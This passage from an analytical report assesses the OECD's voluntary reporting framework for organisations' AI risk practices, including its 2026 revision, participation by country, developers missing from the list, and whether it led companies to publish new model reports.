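Reporting seems to have helped some participants internally. To answer the framework's 39 questions, a company has to find out which team is responsible for what, gather policies from different departments and notice where it has none. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that participants said this helped them coordinate and clarify roles. Bogen and colleagues also describe internal benefits, such as a shared vocabulary for discussing risk.

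These benefits are plausible, but the evidence comes from people who volunteered for the exercise and had good reason to present it as worthwhile. In their survey, Bogen and colleagues asked whether completing the report had encouraged changes to an organisation's policies, but they do not report how many respondents said it had. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, are also donors to Brookings, though the researchers state that no donation influenced their findings.

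The Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports, which would have made the framework more like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but participants objected. The companies' reluctance is understandable, since such an open-ended questionnaire would be hard to score fairly. But without scores or comparable answers, a company with weak practices has little reason to worry that the framework will expose it.

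### Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

The OECD launched a revised version on 28 May 2026 in Paris, beside a meeting of G7 technology ministers. It had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries. OECD (2026) lists four main changes:

- a simpler and more structured form, intended especially for small and medium-sized firms;
- separate treatment of model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions that concern it;
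- a connection to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so that organisations can cite the ones they use;
- coverage of newer technology, including AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

The first two changes deal with complaints Bogen and colleagues had reported. TELUS Digital, for instance, had marked several sections of the old form as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. The researchers had also recommended that organisations disclose which parts of their reports an independent auditor had checked, and that the OECD add quantitative measures, but neither is among the main changes the OECD announced. On its list of reports, the OECD still states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit.

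The revision has extended the framework beyond large model developers, which was its aim according to the OECD's press release. By late November 2026 the list had 35 new reports, for a total of 60.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
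| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and AI21 Labs, had gone more than a year without a new report. Under the original rules, the OECD could have delisted them for that, but their old reports were still listed, so the yearly requirement does not seem to be strict.

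The other 19 reports came from newcomers. Ten were from France, where no organisation had reported in 2025, while only three came from Canada and two each from Japan and the United States. A simpler form could have attracted small firms in any country, so it seems likely that encouragement from the French government or French industry groups made the difference. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new version. Similarly, Japan, where the process began, had supplied more of the early reports than any other country. This pattern is fairly good evidence that governments can recruit companies to a voluntary scheme, although a French start-up can describe its risk policies to the OECD without publishing anything about a model.

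Pledges to take part have been less reliable than in the first round. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new questionnaire, and the OECD encouraged them to do so by 1 September to be included in its next review. Only about 20 of them were on the list by late November. Amazon, Mistral, SoftBank and the French consultancy Capgemini had pledged but were not on it. The September date was not a firm deadline, and some of these organisations may still report.

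### The developers that have not reported

Several leading developers, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, have never submitted a report. Meta and Mistral are the most surprising, because both helped to design the framework, though Mistral has pledged to use the new version. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force had reported when Bogen and colleagues carried out their study.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing, but they probably could not have taken part, because China is not an OECD member and has not adopted the organisation's recommendation on AI. The original rules also excluded companies from the United Arab Emirates, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which had both signed the Seoul commitments. The framework therefore leaves out some of the developers that outsiders know least about.

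A company missing from the list may still be open about its models. IBM, which came top of the 2025 transparency index, has not reported to the OECD. Five of the 13 companies in that index had submitted reports by the end of 2025, and they averaged 45 points, compared with about 38 for the other eight. Without IBM, the average for the non-participants falls to about 30. Companies that report to the OECD tend to be somewhat more open, but the sample is small, and the framework may not be the reason, since a company that already publishes a lot can complete the questionnaire with less work.

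### Whether the framework led to any new model reports

No company is known to have published its first model report because of the framework. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon had all begun publishing such reports well before the OECD launched it, so the framework could only have helped the practice spread further.

Any effect is more likely among companies that had published little before, such as some of the Japanese technology firms. To detect an effect, a researcher would need to identify each participant's first model report, check whether it appeared after February 2025, and ask the company why it had published. Bogen and colleagues did not set out to do this, and they give no example of a new model card that resulted from the questionnaire. They recommend that the OECD ask companies how the questionnaire has changed their practices.

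Another reason to expect little effect is that a company without a model report can answer the transparency question by describing its private arrangements with customers. In the first round, the OECD found that companies selling to the public often published model cards, while those selling to other businesses often shared such information only with their clients. The questionnaire lets these suppliers explain their practice but gives them no strong reason to change it, since their customers may already have the information they need, even if researchers and the public do not.

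Still, the framework could have less visible effects. An employee who wants the company to publish a system card can point out that the OECD will ask about it every year and that the answer will be public. Some managers would probably rather publish a short card than admit to having none. Governments could strengthen this incentive by considering the reports when they buy AI systems, as Bogen and colleagues suggest. In *Hiroshima AI Process*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed the first reports but urged the G7 to turn the code's principles into enforceable law.

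Defenders of the framework can fairly object that it was never meant to produce system cards. Its stated purposes are to make organisations' risk practices easier to compare and to spread good ones. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* calls it a "cultural intervention" that leads companies to reflect on their practices and disclose things they might otherwise have kept private. Several participants argued there that people should celebrate even a modest report, because cautious companies would stay away if critics attacked every weak answer.

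This defence is strongest for organisations that do not develop frontier models. RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, reported in 2026. Its passengers and staff have an interest in how it chooses and supervises AI systems, though nobody would expect it to publish a 200-page system card. None of the three sets of commitments had led organisations like RATP to disclose anything. In two years, the OECD has obtained public answers from 44 organisations, many of which were unlikely to sign a White House pledge.

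The claim that organisations learn from one another is harder to assess. Bogen and colleagues found that participants see the reports as a way to learn how others manage risk, and that business customers can use them when choosing a supplier. But they found that differences in scope and detail make such comparisons difficult. The separate questions for developers and deployers in version 2.0 should make this easier. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* began a series of analyses of the new reports in late 2026, and the second instalment, *Governing agentic AI*, covers how organisations control AI agents.

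The framework does not replace system cards, even for deployers, because a supplier's description of its general risk policies does not explain how a particular model fails. Bogen and colleagues note that deployers may struggle to adopt AI if developers give them too little information beyond public model and system cards.
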